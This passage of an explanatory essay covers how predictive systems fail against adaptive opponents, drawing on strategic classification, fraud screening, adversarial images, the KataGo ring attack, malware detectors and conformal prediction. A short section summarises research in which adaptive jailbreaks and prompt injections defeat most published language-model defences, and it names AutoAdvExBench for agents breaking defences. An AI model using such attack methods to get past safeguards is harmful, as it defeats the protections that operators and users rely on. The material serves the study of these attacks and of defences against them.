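Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. A person then gets in if he can afford the cheapest state the rule accepts, whatever else it accepts. Jury therefore loses nothing by replacing a complicated rule with a single price threshold, and it can find a good threshold by trying different values on its labelled examples. Hardt and colleagues prove that this method gets arbitrarily close to the best accuracy possible under gaming. That accuracy may still be poor if expensive states have little to do with merit.

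For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that some kinds of rule that a computer can learn from examples become unlearnable when people respond strategically, even if the costs are very simple. Learning becomes possible again when the rules and costs are restricted to ones with enough geometric structure.

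Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They invented a cost for changing each of 15 features, then deliberately gave their algorithm somewhat wrong costs. It still beat a standard classifier when the simulated spammers did only a little gaming. This suggests a rough idea of the costs can be enough. However, the wrong costs were distorted versions of the right ones, and the test did not measure how real spammers would respond to the classifier.

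### Costly features and causal features

The merchants' bar of 70 works only while a point of faking costs 1. If the price drops to 0.5, merchants can afford 20 points and everyone from 50 up passes again, so the company has to raise the bar to 80. At 0.2 per point, the right bar would be 110, but the scale ends at 100, so no bar helps.

This is why proxy features fail against an opponent, who can easily change them without changing the outcome. In the Apontador test, Hardt and colleagues based the difficulty of changing each feature on what a spammer would lose by changing it. A spammer who wants to send readers to a malicious website needs the link, but hardly cares how many words the message has. A filter that relies on the link will therefore remain more accurate than one that relies on length, even if both were equally accurate on old messages.

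A feature can also stay predictive because it causes the outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as a change that affects the prediction but not the outcome, and improvement as a change that affects both. Its example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get the job also become more skilled, and the prediction stays accurate. If skilled people simply like to contribute, the extra contributions raise an applicant's score but not their skill.

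The company's records of past applicants could look the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from a good test result which case it is in. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which. They add that a rule that uses only a non-causal feature can still encourage improvement if the easiest way to change that feature involves changing its cause. For instance, an exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but students who find studying easier than cheating will learn something.

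Causal features are less useful against fraud than in hiring, because few of the inputs to a payment screen cause fraud. Most are traces of fraud or steps in carrying it out, so it matters more how hard they are for a thief to avoid. A thief has to send the money somewhere he can collect it, and if he leaves it in the receiving account for a week to look normal, the bank might recall it. An account that empties within minutes is therefore a better warning sign than the hour of the payment, which he can easily change.

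Those costs can also change. An account's age is expensive to fake until someone starts selling old accounts. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies firms whose decisions affect the future cost of gaming in ways they can't fully predict. For example, lax oversight now can make gaming cheaper later.

### When retraining settles down

Most institutions respond to these changes by retraining. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when retraining works. In their game, a decision-maker first deploys a model, generally without knowing how the population's data will change in response. Instead of individual costs, the theory uses a "distribution map", a fixed function from each possible model to the data that would result from using it. Strategic classification is a special case, and they also list fraud detection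 as an application.

They distinguish two properties of a model. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives back the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that would result from that other model's use. The bank has no reason to retrain a stable model, but a different model might still let less fraud through.

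Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges to a stable model:

ε < γ / β.

- **ε** is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model.
- **β** measures how sharply the slope of the error function can change when the model or the data change.
- **γ** measures how strongly the error function curves around its lowest point, which determines how firmly the data pin down one best model.

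Each round of retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the round before. If that ratio is 0.5 and the first change has size 1, the next changes are at most 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the model settles quickly. At a ratio of 1 or more, the changes are no longer guaranteed to shrink, and retraining can cycle without settling. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so each retrained model makes its own prediction wrong.

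Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with real credit records of 18,357 loan applicants. They assumed that applicants could change three of the ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and would change each in proportion to the weight the bank's model gave it. Repeated retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but diverged when they responded strongly.

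Later work makes stability look easier to reach but less reassuring. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a wide class of continually updated methods will reach it, provided that in the long run they do about as well on average as the best fixed model in hindsight. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible error on the data it brings about. Searching directly for the best model isn't a general solution either, since *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes finding it in strategic classification as computationally intractable.

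The assumption that matters most against a fraudster is that the distribution map never changes, so that using the same model in different years would produce the same data. Loan applicants who tidy up their credit lines may come close to meeting this assumption, but a gang that invents a new trick violates it, because the old model now produces different data. Gangs can also react more strongly to small changes in a model than the theory allows. If a new rule makes card fraud slightly unprofitable, a gang may abandon it altogether and start telephoning customers.

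### A failure that looks like success

Suppose fraudsters find a way around the invented bank's screen, and the share of fraud it catches falls from 90% to 30%. The numbers of honest and fraudulent payments stay the same. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a case in which the screen works as well as before but fraud has fallen by two thirds.

| Per day | Before | The screen fails | Fraud falls by two thirds |
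|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
| Alerts | 10,890 | 10,290 | 10,296 |
| Fraud that reviewers confirm | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| Fraud that the screen misses | 100 | 700 | 33 |

The bank sees only the alerts and the confirmed fraud, which are almost the same in the last two columns. The share of alerts that are true falls from 8.3% to 2.9% in both. A manager who sees confirmed fraud drop from 900 to 300 might well conclude that the screen has deterred fraudsters.

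Repeating the original test wouldn't correct this impression. The stored payments predate the new trick, so the screen still catches 90% of the fraud among them.

The bank will eventually learn which frauds it missed, because defrauded customers complain. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) notes that in automated fraud screening, payments that pass eventually get a correct label, while those the system blocks may never get one. The invented bank reviews its alerts, so it gets labels for both, but the labels for missed fraud arrive late. If complaints take 30 days (an invented delay), the failed screen will let through 18,000 extra frauds before the first one appears in the bank's figures. At the €76 average for card fraud, those frauds total about €1.4 million.

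Insurers, like network operators and armies, may never discover some of their mistakes. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) point out in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* that insurers observe fraud only in the claims they investigate, typically those with the highest scores.

Retraining can then make the failure worse. If the bank retrains before the complaints arrive and assumes every unflagged payment is honest, it will label 700 of each day's 1,000 frauds as honest in the new training data. The retrained model may associate signs of the new trick with honest customers.

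### Opponents who don't fit the models

The game models assume that opponents are rational and that the designer knows their costs. Dalvi and colleagues call the assumption of optimal play "highly unrealistic". A clumsy spammer does less damage than their model predicts, so the theory is too pessimistic about the filter in that case. But honest people don't respond optimally either. Suppose the deserving merchants at 60 to 69 refuse to fake, or don't know how. The company's bar of 70, which made no errors in the model, then rejects all ten.

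Costs are even harder to estimate in war. A bank can reasonably guess what a stolen €76 is worth to a thief, but a commander has much less idea what an enemy would spend on decoys to protect one headquarters, or to make an attacker strike a hospital and take the blame.

More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) has people estimate the rule from the data they can see, instead of assuming they know it exactly. But *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) still assumes that the designer knows every manipulation open to each person. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, classify problems by how much information is available about the distribution map, which helps in judging whether a theorem applies. A bank has almost no information about that map when it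 faces a trick that nobody has seen.

The theory can show that a screen will fail if an opponent can do certain things for a given amount of money or effort, but not how often real opponents can do them. Researchers can use laboratory attacks to measure some of what is possible, and records of systems in use to learn some of what happens. An unfamiliar opponent also undermines the statistical guarantees behind many uncertainty estimates, because those guarantees assume that new cases resemble old ones.

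### What each remedy costs

The direct way to get the missing labels is to check a random sample of the payments the screen passed. Suppose the invented bank checks 1,000 of them a day. After ten days it should have found about one fraud if the screen is working and about seven if it has failed, a difference that chance would rarely produce. At three minutes each, the checks take 50 hours a day, which requires about six reviewers beyond the 68 the bank already needs. If the bank uses its existing reviewers instead, they will leave 1,000 alerts unread each day, which would normally contain about 83 frauds.

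Audits also depend on the reviewer recognising fraud. Phoning the customer works when a thief has stolen her card details, but if a fraudster has talked her into making the payment, she may insist it is genuine.

Revelas and colleagues propose a compromise in which insurers investigate each claim with a probability proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. In their simulations, always investigating the highest-scoring claims could leave the model permanently wrong, while the randomised method appeared to learn the right answer. They don't prove this in general, and the fraud they simulate doesn't adapt. Under their method, an opponent who knows how to lower his score would also lower his chance of being investigated. A plain random sample avoids that weakness but is less efficient.

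A recent example from outside fraud shows that a predictor can miss many cases even when its flags are usually right. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines an AI-generated label on job postings that was right about 95% of the time when it flagged a posting. An estimate that relied on the label was still nearly 40% too low, mostly because the label missed postings it should have flagged. Checking 350 postings was enough to locate the problem. Nobody was trying to hide the missed postings, so an opponent's cases could well be harder to find.

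Random audits have to cover far more decisions to correct errors than to detect that a system is failing. To guarantee that no more than 5% of final decisions are wrong, however bad the system is, people would have to check each decision with 95% probability. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses this as its baseline and tries to reduce the work by choosing which decisions to audit. If a bank chose them by the system's own confidence, it would have to consider whether fraudsters can raise that confidence.

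Retraining needs these fresh labels and takes time, and the new trick keeps working in the meantime. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem gives some reason to expect retraining to settle if people respond mildly and predictably. Against someone who keeps inventing tricks, the bank should budget for retraining as a permanent expense.

To commit to a robust rule, the bank relies on features that are hard to fake and sets the threshold expecting customers to game it. The bank gives up the accuracy that easily faked proxies provide while nobody is exploiting them, and some honest customers must meet a stricter standard. In return, the rule depends less on secrecy, which Hardt and colleagues consider a poor defence because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Tests of explanations address whether giving reasons for individual decisions helps outsiders learn the rule faster.

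The bank could also send more of its doubtful cases to human reviewers. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) uses the same order of play as Hardt and colleagues, and finds that decision-makers tend to abstain more often when the people they judge respond strategically. Each abstention adds three minutes of review.

If a bank can adopt only one of these measures, random audits are probably the best choice. Without them, it has to wait for complaints to find out whether a retrained model or a stricter rule has reduced fraud or only how much of it the bank detects.

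## Laboratory tests of predictors under attack

Researchers can look for weaknesses in a predictive system before a real opponent does by playing the opponent themselves. They take a trained system, decide what changes the attacker may make, and count how often those changes produce the wrong answer the attacker wants. These tests have found serious failures in systems that do extremely well on ordinary cases.

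An ordinary test measures the average error over a set of cases. In an attack test, the attacker picks the most damaging change for each case, so the quantity of interest is different:

error under attack = average over cases of (the largest error that any allowed change can cause).

Researchers usually can't check every allowed change, so they search for damaging ones. A successful attack proves that the worst-case error is at least as high as the error it caused. If an attack fails, the system may be robust, or the attacker may not have searched well enough.

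### Pictures that fool a classifier

The modern work began with image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small for a person to see could make a network classify a picture differently. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Pictures that fooled one network often fooled others, even networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different pictures. An opponent without a copy of the system he wants to defeat may therefore be able to develop an attack on a substitute.

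Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that networks give wrong answers to adversarial examples with high confidence, so sending only low-confidence cases to a person could miss them. They attributed the errors to the networks' largely linear behaviour. In a linear model, many tiny changes can add up to a large one. As an invented example, suppose a picture has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and an attacker shifts each input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score. Each shift adds only 0.001, but together they add 10. Linearity would also explain why the same picture fools several networks, since networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights.

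Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that networks rely on patterns that do predict the right answer but are fragile and invisible to people. To test this, they altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, and labelled them to match. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. Networks trained on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information.

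If Ilyas and colleagues are right, these patterns are proxy features that pass every ordinary test and that no reviewer can spot. Removing them would also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat, whereas fixing a bug need not. Their theory is probably incomplete, however. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are as useful as natural ones. If they are, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes some adversarial examples that don't use such patterns and look more like blind spots of one particular trained network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues mathematically that vulnerability to small changes is typical of a standard design for image classifiers, rather than limited to a few badly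 built networks.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. The public leaderboard RobustBench compares the results. One of its main tests uses small photographs in ten categories and lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%, which a person would barely notice. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended models on that list, published from 2018 to 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten models from it, with accuracies under attack from 43% to 71%, so even the best got about three pictures in ten wrong.

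Such scores depend heavily on which attack is used and how much it may change the picture. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists accuracies for one defence of 84% to 86% on untouched pictures, 60% to 62% under the weakest attack and 48% to 50% under the strongest. Tests also limit the size of the change, though an army that repaints its vehicles doesn't have to observe any such limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) varied this limit for a small network with adversarial training. The network got 47% right when changes were limited to the usual 8 steps, 33% at 12, 22% at 16 and 11% at 32, where guessing would get 10%.

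### Beating a superhuman Go program

Image classifiers may be easy to fool because they don't understand pictures very well, so Go is a better test of whether skill brings robustness. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person, and they learn by playing against an opponent (a copy of themselves). An attacker can change the board only by making legal moves, like any other player.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to look ahead through possible continuations. Search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program could query KataGo's network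 on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games.

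Because this attack could be dismissed as a quirk of the scoring rules, the researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass. The attacker then lost every game. But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, the new attacker learned a quite different method. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This attacker won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, where a move can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

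The attacker plays Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of a lost game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

People could repeat the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, studied the computer attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program available on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs. The computer attacker did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against one and 3.5% against another. Pelrine, by contrast, understood the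 idea and could adapt it, which is worrying for anyone who relies on secrecy to protect a system.

The obvious defence is to train KataGo on the attack. In December 2022 its developer began using positions in which the attack was under way as the starting point for 0.08% of training games. The old attacker soon lost nearly all its games. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same ring.

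*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The researchers attacked later versions of KataGo that had been trained on many more ring positions. They also ran a nine-round arms race in which the attacker and the defender took turns training against each other. They then built a new Go program on a transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from the design that the leading programs share. This program reached roughly the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. The table shows how these programs fared against newly trained attackers. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary.

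| Defended program | Attacker | KataGo's or its successor's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick: KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from outside the arms race | 512 | 81% |
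| After nine rounds | Same outside attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search combined with adversarial training can make a weakness harder to exploit. The outside attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits rarely won at 4,096. But that attacker had needed less than 5% of the defender's computing, and each defended program still lost often to some new attacker. After nine rounds, the program could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds but still lost to variants of the ring that look almost the same to a person. KataGo's developer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, also regards several of these attacks as the same ring weakness. The program had apparently learned to avoid particular rings but not the general pattern, which a person learns after seeing one or two.

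When Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer program and a conventional one for comparison, both became more vulnerable to the original ring attacker as they became stronger. The programs trained on games against themselves, so their training presumably included few opponents who played badly in this particular way. That fits Wang and colleagues' explanation of the early passes, that the positions were very unlike those in KataGo's training games. The attacker's own network evaluated those positions almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to evaluate them if it trains on them.

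### Malware detectors in the order of time

Malware researchers don't have to invent all the attacks they test, because criminals have been writing new programs to get past detectors for decades. Old collections of apps therefore show how opponents adapted, as long as researchers train the detector on earlier apps and test it on later ones.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined Android malware detectors with nearly perfect reported results. Researchers usually shuffled all the apps, trained a detector on most of them and tested it on the rest. The detector could then learn from apps that appeared after the ones it was tested on. Malware comes in families of close relatives, so a single later variant in the training data can help a detector recognize earlier ones. A detector in real use never has that advantage.

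Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which about 10% were malware, and ran two well-known detectors under different rules. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall (the share of malware that gets flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| How they divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
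|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In the third arrangement, a detector can do well just by recognising an app's age, for instance from the version of Android's functions the app uses. Age is then a proxy feature that the researchers accidentally created by combining two collections.

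The share of malware among the test apps also distorted the scores. MaMaDroid, trained mostly on malware and tested in time order, scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were, which is closer to the real share. It caught the same fraction of malware in both tests, so the difference came from false alarms. Correcting both distortions changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score but the lowest one in time order, while a deep-learning detector performed best over the two years.

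Opponents caused only part of the drop from 0.91 to 0.58. Harmless apps also change as developers add features, as *DRMD* (2025) points out, while malware changes to look more like them. A time-ordered test measures the combined effect, which is what a detector's owner needs to know, but it can't show how much of the loss opponents caused. The size of the loss also depends on the collection of apps tested. *LAMDA* (2025) tested four common detectors on apps from as late as 2025 and found that scores declined over the years, but the same detectors' scores changed only modestly on an older collection. Retraining helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the original work, found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently.

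Other researchers write their own attacks on malware detectors. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) separates attacks on the table of features that a detector reads from attacks on the program itself. Attacks on the table are easier to study, but the altered table may not correspond to any program that runs. Attacks on the program produce working malware, and the attacker usually has to work without seeing inside the detector. According to *REPLICANT* (2026), existing attacks on working Android apps typically target one detector and use its confidence scores to guide the search. A criminal may not see those scores and may learn only whether the app got through.

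Competitions now try to cover these differences. The one described in *DeepTrust* (2025) had separate tracks for altered features, altered apps and drift over time. In the track for altered apps, detectors competed on how much malware they caught. False alarms on harmless apps were capped at 1%, which prevented a detector from resisting every attack by flagging every app.

The same distinction applies to payments. A fraudster can't shift every input by 3%, as an attacker can with a photograph, because the altered payment still has to reach him. A test that freely edits rows in a payment table would overstate what he can do with some features, and it could miss tricks outside the table, such as telephoning the customer. Some malware researchers use similar limits to build detectors whose score can rise but never fall when someone adds material to a program. Padding malware with innocent content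 then doesn't help an attacker, although he may still be able to remove or replace something. Such a rule would have stopped the simulated spammer who beat a filter by adding words.

### Why a fixed set of attacks proves little

Suppose a filter blocks 99 of 100 known tricks. If testers try each trick once and average the results, they will report that attacks succeed 1% of the time. But an attacker who can keep trying will find the trick that works and then use it every time, so his success rate will approach 100%. He can also invent a trick that wasn't on the list, as the Go attackers did against programs that no longer lost to the old attack.

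Developers usually know the standard attacks when they design a defence, and they keep adjusting it until those attacks fail. A good result then partly measures how well they have fitted the defence to the test, even if they did so unintentionally. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows or can probe the finished defence and changes the attack to suit it.

The clearest recent evidence comes from language models. A filter that labels messages as harmful or safe is a predictive system, and its opponents write messages to get the wrong label. The message may be a jailbreak, which is meant to get a model to produce material it should refuse, or a prompt injection, which hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against these attacks. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers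 who put considerable effort into adapting to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human testers succeeded in every scenario, including those where an attack that was not adapted to the defence never worked.

Work from 2026 mostly agrees. In tests on a fairly small model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that several defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) ran an adaptive jailbreak that succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended system. One safeguard reduced that to 97.9%, and another to 93.4%.

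These results are harsh, but the original developers weren't necessarily careless. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which also re-tests published defences with an attacker who knows them, attributes its results to a harder test and does not present them as a correction of the earlier papers. Some defences also hold up better. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports one that stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The sample was small, with a confidence interval from 70% to 95%, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to serious. A second layer in the same system is more promising. It is a boundary outside the model that prevents text from untrusted sources from gaining the system's authority, however the model interprets that text. No attacker in the tests got past it. A bank's cap on transfers to new payees works similarly, limiting a thief's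 gain even if he has completely fooled the fraud screen.

### What a real opponent has to pay

An attack that works in the laboratory shows that a system has a weakness, but not how often anyone will exploit it. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to study Go. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them. Ordinary use by thousands of skilled people was a poor way to find them, though most of those people were trying to learn from KataGo and had little to gain by breaking it.

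Money may not be the main obstacle for a criminal. The ring attacker took about 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, which would cost roughly €22,000 at an invented price of €10 a day. A gang would recover that from about 290 card frauds of the average European size. The invented bank's failed screen missed 600 extra frauds a day, so if an attack on a payment screen cost about as much as one on KataGo, it would pay for itself in about half a day. That comparison isn't reliable, but it suggests that computing costs alone won't protect a bank.

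Access is probably a bigger obstacle. The Go attackers could query a copy of KataGo's network as often as they liked. A fraudster can query a bank's screening system only by sending payments through it, and he may lose a stolen card or an account with each attempt. He can try to get around this by practising on a substitute, since some attacks carry over from one system to another, or by buying information from someone who has worked at the bank. Attackers also need skill, which may become easier to obtain. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break published defences of image classifiers on their own.

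Researchers who run laboratory attacks usually forbid changes that a person would notice, stop when their budget runs out and attack only the model. A real opponent can make a crude change if nobody is checking, bribe a reviewer or wait for a public holiday, when fewer reviewers are working. A laboratory test can therefore understate the danger from an opponent with more options than the rules allowed, though it can also overstate the danger from one who has little access.

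A bank can at least check its test results against later complaints, but an army may get no similar evidence about its targeting software in peacetime. The software may meet no determined opponent, and an enemy who had discovered a flaw would have good reason to wait for a war to exploit it.

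## Proofs and benchmark tests of uncertainty estimates

KataGo's estimated chance of winning was still high shortly before it lost its stones to the ring attack, so an operator who relied on that estimate would have had no reason to step in. Uncertainty estimates can fail against an opponent, but there is still a good case for requiring them.

### What an estimate makes possible

If a bank knows which predictions are doubtful, it can delay the payments they concern until someone has phoned the customer, and let the rest through. A commander can wait for another image of a building if the prediction about it is doubtful. Reviewers can spend their time on the cases where they are most likely to change the outcome.

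The costs of errors and of review determine which cases to send to a person. Suppose a missed fraud costs €76, as before, wrongly blocking an honest payment costs €20, and a review costs €3 and always gives the right answer. (The last two figures are invented, and real reviewers make mistakes.) If *p* is the probability of fraud, passing the payment has an expected cost of €76 × *p*, which is less than €3 when *p* is below about 4%. Blocking it has an expected cost of €20 × (1 − *p*), which is less than €3 when *p* is above 85%. The screen should abstain and send the payment to a reviewer when *p* is between 4% and 85%. A fraudster can avoid review by getting the estimated probability for his payment below 4%.

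Estimates also make overconfidence measurable. If a vendor calls its screen "highly reliable", a customer can't test the claim. If the screen outputs probabilities, the customer can sort past cases into groups with similar probabilities and compare each group with what happened:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |stated probability − observed frequency|.

Suppose a system gives 600 of 1,000 alerts a 90% probability of fraud and the other 400 a 60% probability. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are fraud, the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points. A system with a low calibration error can still be useless. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a screen that gives every payment a 0.1% probability of fraud is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

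*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how many errors an uncertainty estimate can catch. The researchers, from Amazon Web Services and the bank HSBC, had three language models debate multiple-choice questions in eight fields, including law and health. Acting on an answer as soon as the models agreed on it led to error rates of up to 32.1%. By the final round, the models had agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases, and a rule based on their stated probabilities would have sent 81.9% of those to a person.

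A rule that escalated everything would have caught all 586, so the rule's accuracy when it acted also matters. Among the cases it settled before the final round, 90.0% to 96.8% of its answers were right, depending on the field. That was up to 22.1 percentage points better than acting on agreement. The gain came from leaving the harder questions to people, not from any improvement in the models' answers. Nobody in this test was trying to mislead the models.

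### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons, which *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with handwriting and mushrooms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world. A scrawled "5" can look exactly like an "S", and studying more handwriting won't settle which one the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about mushrooms is unsure whether a particular one is poisonous, but could find out by learning more.

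A new fraud trick creates epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of knowledge, because the bank has no examples of the trick. A bank most needs to detect this kind, but a single probability can't show it. As *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out, someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a probability of 50%. A bank can try to tell the cases apart by training several models and checking whether they agree. If ten models all give a payment a 50% probability of fraud, the evidence is probably ambiguous. If five give 5% and five give 95%, the average is still 50%, but the models have learned different things about payments like this one.

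Most classifiers output only one set of probabilities. They compute a number *z* for each label and convert these numbers with a formula called softmax:

probability of label *k* = exp(*z* for label *k*) / sum of exp(*z*) over all labels.

Softmax divides 100% among the labels the model was trained on, however unfamiliar the case is. Suppose a fraud screen has learned from accounts up to three years old that older accounts are safer. Its *z* for "honest" exceeds its *z* for "fraud" by the account's age in years. It gives a three-year-old account a 95% probability of being honest and a ten-year-old account 99.995%, although it has never processed an account that old. A fraudster who buys a ten-year-old account benefits from this unsupported confidence.

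*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) cites statements by many researchers as evidence that softmax confidence is generally believed to be unsuitable for measuring lack of knowledge. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) starts from the same criticism and develops a different score. Softmax confidence still has some value, since simple cut-offs on the probabilities caught about as many wrong agreements in the debate experiment as the more elaborate rule.

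### Split conformal prediction

The more elaborate rule used conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers designed to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer, and α is the share of misses the user will accept. In the common "split" version, the user keeps some labelled cases out of training and uses them to set a threshold. A bank that sorts payments into "honest", "stolen card" and "manipulated customer", with *n* = 99 held-out cases and α = 0.1, would do the following.

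1. Run the trained model on the 99 payments, whose true labels the bank knows.
2. Score each payment as 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true label. If the model gave the truth 80%, the score is 0.2. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.6.
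4. For a new payment, score every possible label in the same way and include each one at or below 0.6, which means each label with a probability of at least 40%.

A payment with label probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5% gets a set with one label. One with 50%, 42% and 8% gets a set with two labels, and one with 36%, 34% and 30% gets an empty set. Wang, Xie and colleagues act automatically if the set has one label, send the set to a person if it has several, and ask for a full review if it is empty.

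The 90% guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the 99 old payments and the new one could be shuffled together without changing their joint probability. The score of the new payment's true label is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st (lowest) to 100th among the 100 scores. If it ranks from 1st to 90th, at most 89 of the old scores are below it, so it is no higher than the 90th old score and the set includes the true label. Otherwise, the set leaves the true label out. The chance of inclusion is therefore 90 in 100, and tied scores can raise it but not lower it.

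The proof holds even for a bad model, which also gets 90% coverage, but its sets contain more labels and are less useful. Very few cases are enough, although with fewer than nine the formula gives a position past the end of the list of scores. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) specifies that the threshold is then infinite, so every set contains every label. Small samples also make coverage less predictable. The 90% is an average over all the batches of 99 the bank might have drawn, and the coverage from any one batch is typically within about three points of it.

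### A guarantee about the average

Prediction sets can have 90% coverage overall and still miss the true answer in every case an opponent controls. This happens if the opponent controls a tenth of the cases and the sets contain the true answer in all the others.

When crimes are rare, this can happen even if exchangeability holds. Only 0.1% of the invented bank's payments are fraudulent. A screen that outputs the set {honest} for every payment has 99.9% coverage, never abstains and catches no fraud.

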